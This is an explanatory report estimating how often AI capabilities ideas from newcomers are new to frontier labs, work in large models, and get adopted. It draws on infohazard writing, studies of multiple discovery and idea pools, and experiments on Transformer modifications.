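# How often newcomers' AI capabilities ideas are new or useful to frontier labs

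## What the question is and how a base rate could answer it

AI safety researchers try to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Many of them believe the danger grows if AI systems become more capable faster than people learn to control them, so they hesitate to do anything that would speed up AI development. A newcomer who has spent a few months reading about language models may think of a change to the training method that, if it worked, would produce the same model with half the computation. Posting the idea on a forum would bring comments and corrections, and perhaps a first contact with working researchers, but it might also give the idea to a company that would use it. The newcomer can rarely tell how likely that is, because these companies keep much of what they have tried secret.

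In this report, a newcomer is someone who is new to AI safety or machine learning and has neither a research record nor access to a frontier lab's internal results. A frontier lab is a company that trains models at or near the current limit of capability. Newcomers are a small part of a group we call outsiders, which includes everyone not employed by a frontier lab, from hobbyists to professors. A capabilities idea is a proposal that, if it worked, would make AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train or run.

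People who discuss whether to share such ideas often call them infohazards. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This covers both the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and knowledge that helps a rival applicant get a job. In fiction, "infohazard" came to mean information that harms whoever learns it. Writers on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about AI safety, therefore coined "exfohazard" for information that is safe for its holder to know but harmful if it reaches others. Their example was the DNA sequence of smallpox, which doesn't harm a person who reads it. A dangerous capabilities idea would also be an exfohazard.

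Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an idea that nobody has tried may not qualify. A training method that gives no gain is not an information hazard, however alarming it looked on paper. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, published a digest of writing on the subject that recommends the phrase "potential information hazard" when there is some chance of harm but no specific reason to expect it. Most newcomers' ideas are at most potential information hazards.

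### The exchange of May 2024

Both positions on sharing appeared on LessWrong in May 2024. *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) claimed that practically all ideas and research about AI are potentially exfohazardous, meaning that they could do harm if they spread. Tamsin Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a group that works on the theory of goal-directed systems. Leake argued that building an aligned superintelligence, one that reliably pursues good aims, is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people with far more money are attempting the latter. On this view, a contribution should be judged by which of these two goals it advances, regardless of its size.

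The user leogao replied that useful capabilities ideas are hard to find, and that a high-level idea is worth little until someone knows it is correct. Another reply, collected in *All of LawrenceC's Comments + Replies*, came from LawrenceC, an alignment researcher who has worked at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. LawrenceC granted that safety researchers in some subfields may publish too readily, but argued that alignment work has produced very few capabilities insights, and possibly none.

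All three were arguing about alignment researchers in general, many of whom have years of experience, so their arguments don't settle the question for newcomers. They also disagree less than their tone suggests. Leake's claim is about what an idea could do, while the replies are about how often ideas do it, and something can be possible but very rare. None of them gave a number. "Potentially", "hard" and "very few" are compatible with both one harmful idea in fifty and one in fifty thousand, and a newcomer deciding whether to post would want to know which.

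A base rate is the share of cases in a defined group, called the reference class, that turn out a certain way, and it is the usual starting estimate for a new case. If two in a hundred patients with a certain cough turn out to have pneumonia, a doctor can start from an estimate of 2% before examining a new patient. Newcomers lack the knowledge of what others have tried that they would need to judge an idea well on its merits. A base rate suits their problem because they could estimate the idea's chances from a record of how similar ideas fared, without that knowledge.

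### Four things that must all go a certain way

Sharing a capabilities idea speeds up AI development only by a particular route. The idea has to be new to the labs. It has to work at scale, which means that it still gives a gain when someone tests it in large models under a fair comparison. Someone at a lab then has to notice it and put it to use. Written as a product of probabilities, this gives

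> chance of harm = P(new to the labs) × P(works at scale, given that it is new) × P(noticed and used, given that it is new and works)

The remaining quantity is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much sooner a result arrives because someone shared an idea. If a lab's staff would have found the same trick three weeks after it was posted, the speed-up is three weeks, however good the trick was. The expected speed-up from one post is the chance of harm multiplied by the average speed-up in the cases where harm occurs.

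Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose that 10% of newcomers' ideas are new to the labs, that 5% of those new ideas work at scale, and that labs notice and use 10% of the ideas that are both new and workable. Then

> 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

If the one idea in 2,000 that gets through brings a result forward by thirty days and the other 1,999 do nothing, the expected speed-up per post is thirty days divided by 2,000, or about 22 minutes, though no actual post has that effect. The average can also mislead if speed-ups are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few cases account for much of the total, because the thirty days would then have to represent many trivial speed-ups and an occasional enormous one.

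Earlier writing on information hazards used a shorter scheme. In one post from Nonlinear's digest, the first step is to judge how "potent" a piece of information is, meaning how many people it would affect, how strongly and for how long. If its potency is low, the author may share it. If its potency is high, the next step is to judge its "counterfactual rarity", meaning how many other people already have the information or soon will. Potent information that is common calls for controls on its use, while potent information that is rare may call for controls on the information itself. Rarity covers two terms in the chain, newness and speed-up. The scheme has no separate terms for the chance that the idea fails or the chance that nobody picks it up. Leaving them out is reasonable for a pathogen's genome that has already been sequenced, but they may matter more than the other terms for an untested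 proposal about neural networks.

The chain also assigns no harm to an idea that the labs already have, but Bostrom gives a reason to doubt this. He describes an "attention hazard", in which merely pointing at a potent idea raises the risk even though the idea is "known", because the pointer shortens a long search for someone looking for a way to do harm. Nonlinear's digest mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible and then happened repeatedly once the possibility got publicity. Leake made a similar point about AI, that people do not already give every public idea the attention it deserves.

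How far this applies to frontier labs is debatable. A poisoner may never have thought about capsules, whereas a lab pays people to look for better training methods and read what others propose, so one more forum post should shift its attention less. But someone at a lab may have read an idea without anyone there planning to try it. It is therefore sensible to count an idea as "new to the labs" if nobody in a position to act on it has it in mind. This definition makes the first probability somewhat higher than a search of the published literature would suggest.

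The formula is also based on the newcomer's worry that speeding up AI development is harmful, which is an assumption rather than a finding. It includes only the harm from sharing an idea and leaves out the benefits, such as feedback, learning and a start in the field.

### Why the three chances cannot come from separate sources

The formula multiplies three rates, which is valid only if each rate describes the ideas that survived the step before. The rates that are easy to find usually describe some other group, so rates from three different sources usually can't be multiplied together.

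The invented figures show how much this can matter. Of 20,000 newcomers' ideas, 10%, or 2,000, are new to the labs. Of those, 5%, or 100, work at scale, and labs use 10% of these, or 10, which is again 1 in 2,000 of all the ideas. The labs already had the other 18,000 ideas, and many of these probably work, because working is one of the main reasons an idea becomes common knowledge. If 30% of them do, that adds 5,400 working ideas, for a total of 5,500, or 27.5% of all 20,000. A careful person who measured that overall rate and used it as the middle term of the formula would get 10% × 27.5% × 10%, or roughly 1 in 360, and would overstate the danger more than fivefold.

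If an idea is easy to have and nobody uses it, a likely explanation is that people tried it and it failed. Being unused is therefore evidence that an idea is useless as well as new, so ideas that seem new because nobody uses them are less useful than average. An idea may also be unused because nobody thought of it or because it needed hardware that did not exist until recently. The worried newcomer has these cases in mind, but an outsider cannot easily tell them from the failures because failed experiments mostly go unreported.

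The error in the last step runs in the opposite direction. An idea that works is more likely to get noticed, because its author can show a result, other people repeat it, and word spreads. If labs use none of the 1,900 new ideas that fail, they use 10 of the 2,000 new ideas, or 0.5%. Taking 0.5% as the chance of being noticed and used would give 10% × 5% × 0.5%, or 1 in 40,000, which understates the danger by a factor of 20. This counts the failures twice, because the 5% already excludes them and the 0.5% counts them again as unused.

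Labs ignore nearly all forum posts, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, since most of those posts may have deserved to be ignored. Many of the simple ideas behind present models turned out to work, which is a weak reason for alarm because everyone now has those ideas.

### Which ideas to count

Even with perfect records there would be no single base rate, because a newcomer's idea belongs to several groups at once. It is among all the ideas newcomers have, and it may also be among those their authors worry about, those their authors have tested in code, or those that end up as published papers. The table uses invented figures for each group to show how the result changes, and only the direction of the changes is supported by an argument.

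| Reference class | New to the labs | Works, if new | Used, if new and works | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All newcomers' ideas | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ideas their authors worry about | 5% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ideas that showed a gain in a small test in code | 5% | 20% | 20% | 1 in 500 |
| Published papers that report a gain | 20% | 20% | 50% | 1 in 50 |

The widest class of ideas has no clear boundary. A thought that someone dropped after ten minutes, on checking a textbook, could count as an idea or not, and including more such thoughts lowers the rate. A claim that 99% of ideas are worthless therefore means little unless we know what counted as an idea.

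Ideas that worry the newcomers who have them are a narrower class, and they may be more dangerous than newcomers' ideas in general if people have some sense of which ideas are powerful. But an idea that seems obviously powerful to a beginner has probably seemed so to others, which makes it less likely to be new. The table is built so that these two effects cancel exactly. In reality either could be larger, and outsiders have little evidence about which is, because people who worry enough to keep quiet leave no record of their ideas.

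A successful test in code shows that an idea is more promising than average, and it also makes the idea more useful to whoever reads about it. leogao's reply to Leake said the value lies in knowing which ideas are correct, and a successful experiment creates a little of that knowledge. The rate for untested ideas therefore no longer applies once a newcomer has run the experiment and posted a graph.

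Published papers leave the best records, but their authors include professors and well-funded research groups, reviewers have compared the papers with earlier public work, and researchers tend not to write up methods that failed. A published method should therefore be more likely to pass each step than a newcomer's idea, so rates from papers are better read as a rough ceiling for newcomers than as an estimate.

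A class can also be defined by how an idea came about. Nonlinear's digest reports the view that an idea someone without technical expertise reached in a day is probably obvious to experts, who most likely find it trivial or unthreatening. A reader's note in the same digest suggests that experts may instead be silent because they have agreed not to publicise the idea. That seems unlikely in a field as large and competitive as machine learning, but it would hardly matter for the newcomer's purpose, since the labs would have the idea either way. Another writer quoted there is less reassuring and credits effective altruists, a community that overlaps heavily with AI safety, with an impressive record of novel and important ideas. That claim is about the community's best work over many years, so it is weak evidence of what an average member would produce in their first month.

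A reasonable way to estimate the rate is to start from the narrowest class with any data and then adjust for how the newcomer differs from its members. No survey appears to have measured the rate for newcomers directly. To do so, researchers would have to collect ideas before anyone knew how they turned out, test them in large models, and persuade a frontier lab to reveal which ones it already had. The tests would be expensive, and the lab would have good commercial reasons to refuse. The existing evidence covers one step at a time and mostly concerns people with more experience than a newcomer, so an estimate based on it has to account for both that difference and the dependence between the steps.

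## How often a newcomer's idea is already known

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, favoured keeping dangerous ideas secret when he joined the alignment community, but later turned against the practice. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that people had many times told him they had an idea that might substantially advance capabilities and was too dangerous to share. When they eventually shared it, he recognised an idea that had been in the public literature for several years, with very mixed evidence that it worked.

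The mixed evidence helps explain why these people had never heard of it. Methods that work well end up in textbooks and code libraries, where beginners meet them early, and methods that plainly fail are rarely published. That leaves many plausible methods that were published but not widely adopted, and a beginner can easily reinvent one. Millidge adds that people who think their idea is dangerous often skip the literature search, because searching is tedious and they don't mean to pursue the idea anyway. They go on believing that dangerous ideas are easy to have, and because they keep the idea secret, they also miss the feedback that would correct them.

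This is one insider's recollection, and he didn't say how many ideas he heard or how many of them were old. He was arguing against secrecy, so he may have more easily remembered cases that suited his argument. He could also judge only the ideas people eventually told him, and someone with a new idea may have had more reason to stay silent. On the other hand, not all of these people were newcomers. Newcomers know the literature less well than most of them did, so the pattern should be at least as common among newcomers.

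### Crowded fields and unpublished failures

Millidge explained the pattern partly by comparing capabilities research to an efficient stock market, where professionals have usually already bought any bargain a casual observer could spot. Far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and capabilities researchers build on each other's work and get quicker, clearer feedback from experiments. An easy improvement therefore shouldn't go unused for long, though Millidge granted that some gaps and easy improvements remain.

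The comparison is imperfect because a trader can act on a mispriced share within seconds, while a researcher needs days or weeks and part of a limited computing budget to test a training method. Good ideas may therefore go untested for some time. Millidge also holds that most advances in machine learning came from a wide network of people in universities and companies rather than from a few geniuses. If so, many people have had ideas that were both new and useful, which is evidence against the claim that the top labs already have every useful idea. Most of those people were trained researchers, however, so the rate for newcomers could still be low.

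His other explanation is that failures go unpublished, so an apparent gap in the literature may be an idea that many PhD students have already tried and abandoned, especially if it is simple and easy to test.

Unpublished failures mostly lower the chance that a newcomer's idea works, and anyone who also uses them to lower the chance that it is new to the labs counts them twice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newcomer has 100 ideas. Published papers describe 70 of them, students tried another 20 and gave up without publishing, labs privately hold 5, and nobody has thought of the last 5. A perfect literature search removes the 70 and leaves 30. Only 5 of those have never occurred to anyone else, but 25 are new to the labs if nobody there has the 20 abandoned ideas in mind. Those 20 are fairly safe to share because they probably don't work. An unpublished failure does make an idea less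 likely to be new if lab staff remember it, perhaps because they ran the experiment before the lab hired them.

### What the labs keep to themselves

A literature search can't find ideas that labs keep private. In the exchange with Leake, LawrenceC said that so much is secret that it's hard to tell where the frontier is, and that people outside the large labs naturally overestimate how new their insights are.

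There may be many such ideas. According to the description of a 2025 Core Memory podcast episode, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has to rank 300 internal research projects at a lab of 500 people. A project isn't the same as an idea, and the figure covers one lab at one moment, but a newcomer can't check an idea against that list.

In January 2025, outsiders got a rare look at what one lab had kept private. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper describing its method. OpenAI's Mark Chen responded that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas that led OpenAI to o1. An outsider who thought of the same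 method in the summer of 2024 could have searched the literature, found no paper describing it, and wrongly concluded that no lab had it.

Others disputed how independent DeepSeek's work had been. Nolan (2025), in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*, reported that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek had used its work (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*). The accusations and Chen's remark could both be true, since a company can work out a training method for itself and still use a rival's outputs in it. In addition, o1 had already shown that such a model was possible, which made it much easier to work out how to build one. Chen's remark also implied that OpenAI had the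 ideas first, which outsiders had to take on trust. We treat the case as fair evidence that a well-staffed company can reach a rival's secret ideas within months of seeing the product, but only weak evidence about what a newcomer could do.

Secrecy also weakens the reassurance, because an idea that one lab already has may be new to another lab that would use it. OpenAI already knew the ideas behind o1 in 2024, but several of its competitors may not have. Posting such an idea would mostly help a trailing lab catch up, so it would probably bring the next advance at the frontier forward by less than posting a discovery new to everyone. But it could still have some effect, particularly if the leading lab speeds up in response to closer competition.

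### How often people make the same discovery

Two companies arriving at the same ideas is an example of what the sociologist Robert Merton called a "multiple", a discovery that several people make independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) applied the term both to near-simultaneous discoveries and to cases in which a scientist unknowingly repeats what someone else found years before. The people in Millidge's account did the latter. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 multiples in 1922, and Merton later assembled 264. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he suggested that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once, rather than the multiples, need explaining. Henry Cavendish, for example, made many discoveries that were still unknown when he died, and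 other scientists made them again independently.

A list of multiples can't show how common they are, however, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers would have had to examine to find them. Merton also noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so they can't tell how many competent people it takes to make a discovery likely. The claim that someone else would have made the discovery may be true when a thousand people are working on a problem but not when only three are.

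Surveys of scientists get a little closer to a rate. Warren Hagstrom surveyed American scientists in 1966, and his article *Competition in Science* (1974) reported that more than 60% of them had lost priority for a discovery to another scientist at least once. That sounds like a lot of duplication, but it is a figure for whole careers. If a scientist completes 30 projects and each has a 3% chance that someone else publishes first, the chance of losing at least one is

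> 1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

The number 30 is only an illustration, but it shows that Hagstrom's result is compatible with a low rate per project.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often separate teams worked on the same project in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these researchers to deposit each structure in a shared database, which typically keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever separate teams deposited the same structure before either could see the other's. Between 1999 and 2017, 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%, were in such races. They also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a team was to lose a race between submitting a paper and publishing it. The biologists estimated 27%, but the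 database showed 3%.

So these specialists worried far too much that someone else had their result, while Millidge's acquaintances worried too little. Fear of being beaten to a result also makes researchers secretive. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared Hagstrom's data with a 1998 survey and found that the share of biologists, physicists and mathematicians who did not feel safe discussing current work with everyone in their area had risen from 49% to 72%. Concern about competitors was the best predictor of this reluctance. The surveys predate modern AI labs, but they suggest that commercial secrecy is only one reason newcomers don't see unfinished work.

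The 5% covers only teams that finished the same work within months of each other, so it isn't the chance that a newcomer's idea is already taken. Those teams were specialists with good reason to avoid proteins that others had already solved, whereas a newcomer who hasn't checked the literature could repeat anything that anyone has ever tried. The newcomer's chance of repeating old work must therefore be higher than a specialist's chance of a tie. How much higher depends on how many ideas there are to find and how many of them people have already found.

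### Counting the ideas nobody has listed

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, studied how often people working separately on the same task come up with the same idea. They used 1,368 product and business ideas from five classes of students, most of whom contributed about five each. Raters read lists of the ideas and marked those that were identical or nearly so. When two ideas counted as a match only if 70% of the raters who had seen both agreed, removing repeats left 87% to 96% of each class's ideas.

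The students had the same training and the same assignment, yet they seldom duplicated each other's ideas. A newcomer therefore can't assume that an idea is common just because other people with the same background are thinking about the same problem.

But each class held only about 50 to 60 people, while a newcomer in machine learning comes after many thousands of researchers. Kornish and Ulrich's model shows how much this matters. If there are T possible ideas, all equally likely to occur to someone, and people have already drawn n times from that pool, the chance that the next idea is new is roughly

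> P(new) = e^(−n/T).

With 2,000 possible ideas, about the estimated size for most of the classes, the chance that the next idea is new is 86% after 300 draws and less than 1% after 10,000. With 100,000 possible ideas, it is still 90% after 10,000 draws. So even though students' ideas rarely overlap, a newcomer to a crowded field could still be almost certain to repeat a known idea, provided the pool of ideas is not too large. In machine learning, the pool also grows, because new hardware and models make new ideas possible.

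One way to estimate the size of such a pool comes from ecology and is called capture-recapture. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them, and later checks how many fish in a second catch have marks. For ideas, suppose that one group lists 50 ways to make training cheaper, a second group independently lists 40, and 10 appear on both lists. A quarter of the second group's ideas were on the first list, which suggests that the first list holds a quarter of all the ideas there are:

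> 50 × 40 / 10 = 200.

The two groups have found 80 different ideas between them, so about 120 remain.

Some ideas are easier to think of than others, but the formula treats them all as equally easy. Both groups tend to list the obvious ideas, and the extra overlap makes the pool look smaller than it is. Suppose there are 500 ideas, 20 of them obvious and 480 obscure. The first group lists 10 obvious ideas and 40 obscure ones, and the second lists 16 obvious and 24 obscure. The first group has half of the obvious ideas, so we'd expect it to have 8 of the second group's 16. It has one in twelve of the obscure ideas, so we'd expect it to have 2 of the second group's 24. That gives 10 in common and an estimate of 200 again, instead of 500. If both groups read the same blogs, their lists would overlap even more and the estimate would be lower still.

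Kornish and Ulrich found this bias in their own data. When they dropped the assumption that all ideas were equally likely, all five of their estimates rose, by 4% to 10%. Even the corrected figures may be too low, because the correction relies on how often ideas appeared in the sample, which provides little information about ideas so obscure that no student had them.

The answer also depends on how finely one distinguishes ideas. Kornish and Ulrich grouped each class's ideas at several levels. The results below are from one class of 58 students, who proposed 290 products for college students.

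| What counts as the same idea | Different ideas found | Estimated total | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially identical product | 271 | 2,334 | 12% |
| Product that meets the same need | 147 | 225 | 65% |
| Product in the same general category | 88 | 103 | 85% |

One class had found nearly all the categories but only a small part of the specific products. The same is probably true of machine learning. Labs have almost certainly considered making a model spend less computation on easy words, but a newcomer's particular rule for deciding which words are easy may well be new. People who disagree about whether newcomers' ideas are known may be describing the ideas at different levels. The useful level for estimating harm is where knowing the idea would save a lab some work. A new detail that any engineer would settle in an afternoon doesn't save much.

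Unusual ideas are not necessarily good ones. Kornish and Ulrich tested whether ideas with fewer similar neighbours got higher ratings from other students, and none of their ten tests showed a significant advantage for the unusual ones. Five showed a small advantage for ideas that resembled many others, possibly because those ideas met a common need. Student ratings of dormitory products are very different from experiments on neural networks. But if the pattern carries over, the ideas most likely to be new to the labs are no more promising than the rest, and may be somewhat less so.

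### Old ideas that are still news

A newcomer who finds their idea in an old paper knows that someone has proposed it, but not whether anyone at a lab remembers the paper or whether the labs know that the idea works. Merton pointed out that scientists often publish findings that go unnoticed until someone else rediscovers them, and that rediscovery makes a finding more likely to become common knowledge in the field. By that reasoning, a forum post that repeats a forgotten idea could have some effect, though probably a tiny one if the post contains no experiments.

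A newcomer's evidence can be new even when the idea is already known. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, was decades old when OpenAI used it to build o1, and researchers had already applied it to language models. OpenAI's competitors didn't know which version would produce long and reliable reasoning in a large model, and DeepSeek's paper made much of that knowledge public. A literature search in early 2024 would have found the general idea many times, but none of these details.

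A newcomer who finds their idea in a five-year-old paper with mixed results can usually stop worrying about posting the idea itself. If they then discover why the results were mixed and how to fix the problem, the old paper is not evidence that any lab already has the fix.

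## How often an untested idea works in large models

Most large language models are Transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Researchers have since proposed many changes to it, usually with experiments that show a gain, but few have caught on. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), working mostly at Google, tried to find out why in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt more than 40 published changes in a single codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They kept the data and nearly all the training settings the same, and where they could, they held either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly equal. They tested the models on predicting text and on tasks such as translation, summarising and answering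 questions. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

Some of the changes that helped were small, such as a new activation function, which is the simple formula a network applies to its signals inside each layer. Others also made the model bigger or slower. Several more had been developed in the same codebase the team used for the test. Their success suggests that a gain can depend on details of the surrounding code, so a newcomer's improvement might disappear when a lab tries it in its own system.

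Narang and colleagues checked two other explanations for the failures. They wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques to check for implementation errors, and all six who replied confirmed that the new version was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, to see whether the methods needed different settings. Only two beat their first attempt. The best reduced its loss, a measure of prediction error, from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182. Testing one method can't rule out that better settings would help others among the 40, but the Universal Transformer was a sensible choice because it had many settings to adjust and its inventors had reported that it beat the standard design.

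### Nineteen changes at a larger scale

A model with 223 million parameters is tiny by today's standards. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the experiment at the Chinese company Tencent with larger models and mostly newer changes. They trained each variant at 1.2 billion parameters on the same 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) with the same training settings. They measured success by average accuracy on 12 standard tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

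Two training runs of the same model give slightly different scores because each run starts from different random numbers. To measure this variation, Zhao and colleagues trained the unmodified baseline three times. Its scores averaged 48.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. They counted a change as a gain only if it beat the baseline by clearly more than this variation.

They also had to allow for the number of comparisons. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, the chance that at least one of them does is

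> 1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62, or 62%.

The Bonferroni correction, the standard remedy for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues describe their set as 20 modifications, but their table of methods includes the unmodified baseline among the 20, so the correct divisor is 19.

| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Changes | Share of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Better, after the correction | 2 | 11% |
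| Better, but only before the correction | 4 | 21% |
| Within the noise | 7 | 37% |
| Worse, but only before the correction | 1 | 5% |
| Worse, after the correction | 5 | 26% |

The gains were much smaller than the losses. The best change, Softpick, added 0.9 percentage points. It alters attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how much each word draws on the others, by setting the weaker links to zero. The worst change, Sigmoid Attention, which also alters attention, subtracted 16 points.

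The other winner, HybridNorm, rearranges the steps that keep signals inside the network at a steady size. Zhao and colleagues tried three times to train it at 3 billion parameters. Each time it diverged at nearly the same point, meaning its numbers went out of control and training failed. Only Softpick, one of the 19 ideas (about 5%), both passed the corrected test and trained successfully at the larger size.

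That figure is less certain than it looks. Softpick's advantage over the baseline, with three runs of each, has a p-value of 0.0053, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about once in 190 tries. Multiplying the p-value by 19, to correct for the 19 changes tested, gives 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. By that stricter test, none of the changes shows a statistically significant gain.

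But the 3-billion-parameter runs suggest a higher success rate. Seven changes that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size completed training at the larger one, and all seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of them had failed the corrected test. Zhao and colleagues ran the larger baseline only once, so if it scored low by chance, all seven changes would look better than they are. Still, the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation measured at the smaller size, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. If all seven gains are real, the success rate is seven in 19, or 37%. Two in 19 is a reasonable middle figure, but the data fit anything from almost none to more than a third.

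A change also has to beat what labs already use, and that standard rises over time. In 2021, Narang and colleagues found that an activation function called GeGLU cut the final loss from 1.838 to 1.792. Zhao and colleagues later found no gain from GeGLU because their baseline already used SwiGLU, a similar function that had reached a loss of 1.789 in the earlier study. A newcomer who tests an idea against an old or simple baseline can therefore measure a real improvement that is of no use to a lab.

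### Why newcomers' ideas probably do worse

The rate of two in 19 is for published methods, so it is a rough upper limit for newcomers' ideas. To be included, a method needed at least one published evaluation in a model of 500 million parameters or more, and enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Nearly all of the 19 had a reported gain.

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers have 100 new ideas. Twenty show a gain in their inventors' own experiments and get published, and 10% of those, or two ideas, hold up in a fair comparison. If none of the 80 abandoned ideas would have worked, the success rate for untested ideas is 2%.

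The study may also have underestimated some methods. Zhao and colleagues didn't adjust the training settings for each method, so a change that needed a different learning rate, for example, was at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that the methods that diverged at 3 billion parameters might train successfully with other settings. Fixed settings make the comparison fair, but a lab that liked an idea would adjust them.

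Zhao and colleagues chose the 19 changes to cover the main parts of a Transformer, not as a complete list or a random sample. Three of the 19 combine two changes, and some are simplified versions of the published methods. One change, a cap on extreme attention scores, almost never took effect in the short training texts, so its score could hardly have differed from the baseline's.

All 19 change the model's architecture, but a newcomer's idea may be about choosing training data, rewarding good answers or prompting a finished model. Neither study gives a rate for those ideas. Architecture may be unusually hard to improve because researchers have worked on the same basic design for years, and a newer area might have more easy gains left.

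Finally, 3 billion parameters is far below the size of the largest models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its latest family of models, describes a version that uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. If training computation is proportional to the product of these two numbers, that version took more than 20,000 times as much as one of Zhao and colleagues' larger runs. A change could start or stop working anywhere in that range.

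### A failed method that DeepSeek repaired

Hyper-connections were one of the five changes that did significantly worse. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a running signal that passes through the network (a residual connection). Hyper-connections replace this signal with several parallel ones and let the model learn how to mix them. Zhao and colleagues' version scored 2 points below the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and diverged at 3 billion.

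They also say that DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model released in 2024, used hyper-connections, which would mean that the method worked in a far larger model. DeepSeek's own papers indicate that this is a mistake. *DeepSeek-V4* lists a modified form of hyper-connections among its upgrades over V3 and describes it as a way to strengthen conventional residual connections. DeepSeek researchers proposed that modified form only in December 2025, a year after V3 came out, in *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

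The modification deals with a specific fault. In hyper-connections, each layer updates the running signals X by the rule

> new X = B·X + C·F(A·X),

where F is the layer itself, A combines the running signals into the layer's input, C spreads its output back over them, and B mixes them with one another. If B makes the signals even slightly larger at each step, the growth compounds. At 5% per layer, the signals after 60 layers would be 1.05⁶⁰, or about 19, times as large. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, training with plain hyper-connections frequently became unstable when many layers were stacked.

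Xie and colleagues restrict B so that the mixing can't amplify the signals. In the form DeepSeek-V4 uses, B has no negative entries, and each row and column adds up to 1. The training program enforces this by rescaling the columns and rows in turn, 20 times.

Zhao and colleagues tested their own version of the method, which kept two running signals, one of them a moving average of earlier outputs. It left out the full mixing because their shared code couldn't accommodate it. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about the original method, which other researchers had published, and even weaker evidence about the repaired form that DeepSeek adopted.

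Whether a newcomer's idea "works" depends partly on whether ideas that need repair count. Plain hyper-connections tend to break in deep networks, but if a newcomer had posted the method on a forum, a lab could still have used it as a starting point. If we count every idea that a lab could repair with reasonable effort, the success rate is higher than the table suggests. But this repair was substantial research in its own right, with 20 authors and a good deal of engineering to keep the extra signals from slowing training down. The original idea would have saved the lab only part of that work.

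DeepSeek's decision to adopt the method also doesn't measure how much it contributes. V4 introduced a new attention design and a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) alongside it, so the finished model's scores can't show how much of the improvement came from each of the three.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Labs can't test every idea they hear about, so untested ideas would be more useful to them if experts could tell from a description whether an idea is good. Two studies suggest that experts find this difficult.

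Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested 43 research ideas from a collection that experts had already rated on paper. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an AI system had generated 24. All proposed new ways of prompting language models. The team randomly assigned each idea to one of 43 researchers, who spent about 100 hours on average carrying it out and writing up the results. Other experts then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

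Reviewers rated the human ideas an average of 4.8 out of 10 for expected effectiveness before anyone ran the experiments, and 4.8 for actual effectiveness afterwards. On this scale, 5 means mixed results, with gains that tend to be very small. The average for the AI system's ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1. That system was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the drop may be smaller with current systems. Even so, a newcomer who develops an idea with a chatbot has reason to be wary of how promising it looks before it is tested.

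The reviewers were right about the human ideas on average but not about which ones would do well. Among the 19 human ideas, the correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, though 19 ideas are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Reviewers of the finished projects also noticed problems that nobody could have seen in a proposal, such as weak comparisons and high running costs.

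In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) set the simpler task of predicting which of two methods compared in a published paper had won on most benchmarks, the field's standard tests. Five researchers with relevant backgrounds judged each of 45 pairs about language models, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. Even the best forecaster on each topic, chosen in hindsight, was right only 60% of the time. When the more mathematical method had lost, the experts often chose it anyway, so impressive mathematics is a poor reason for a newcomer to think an idea dangerous.

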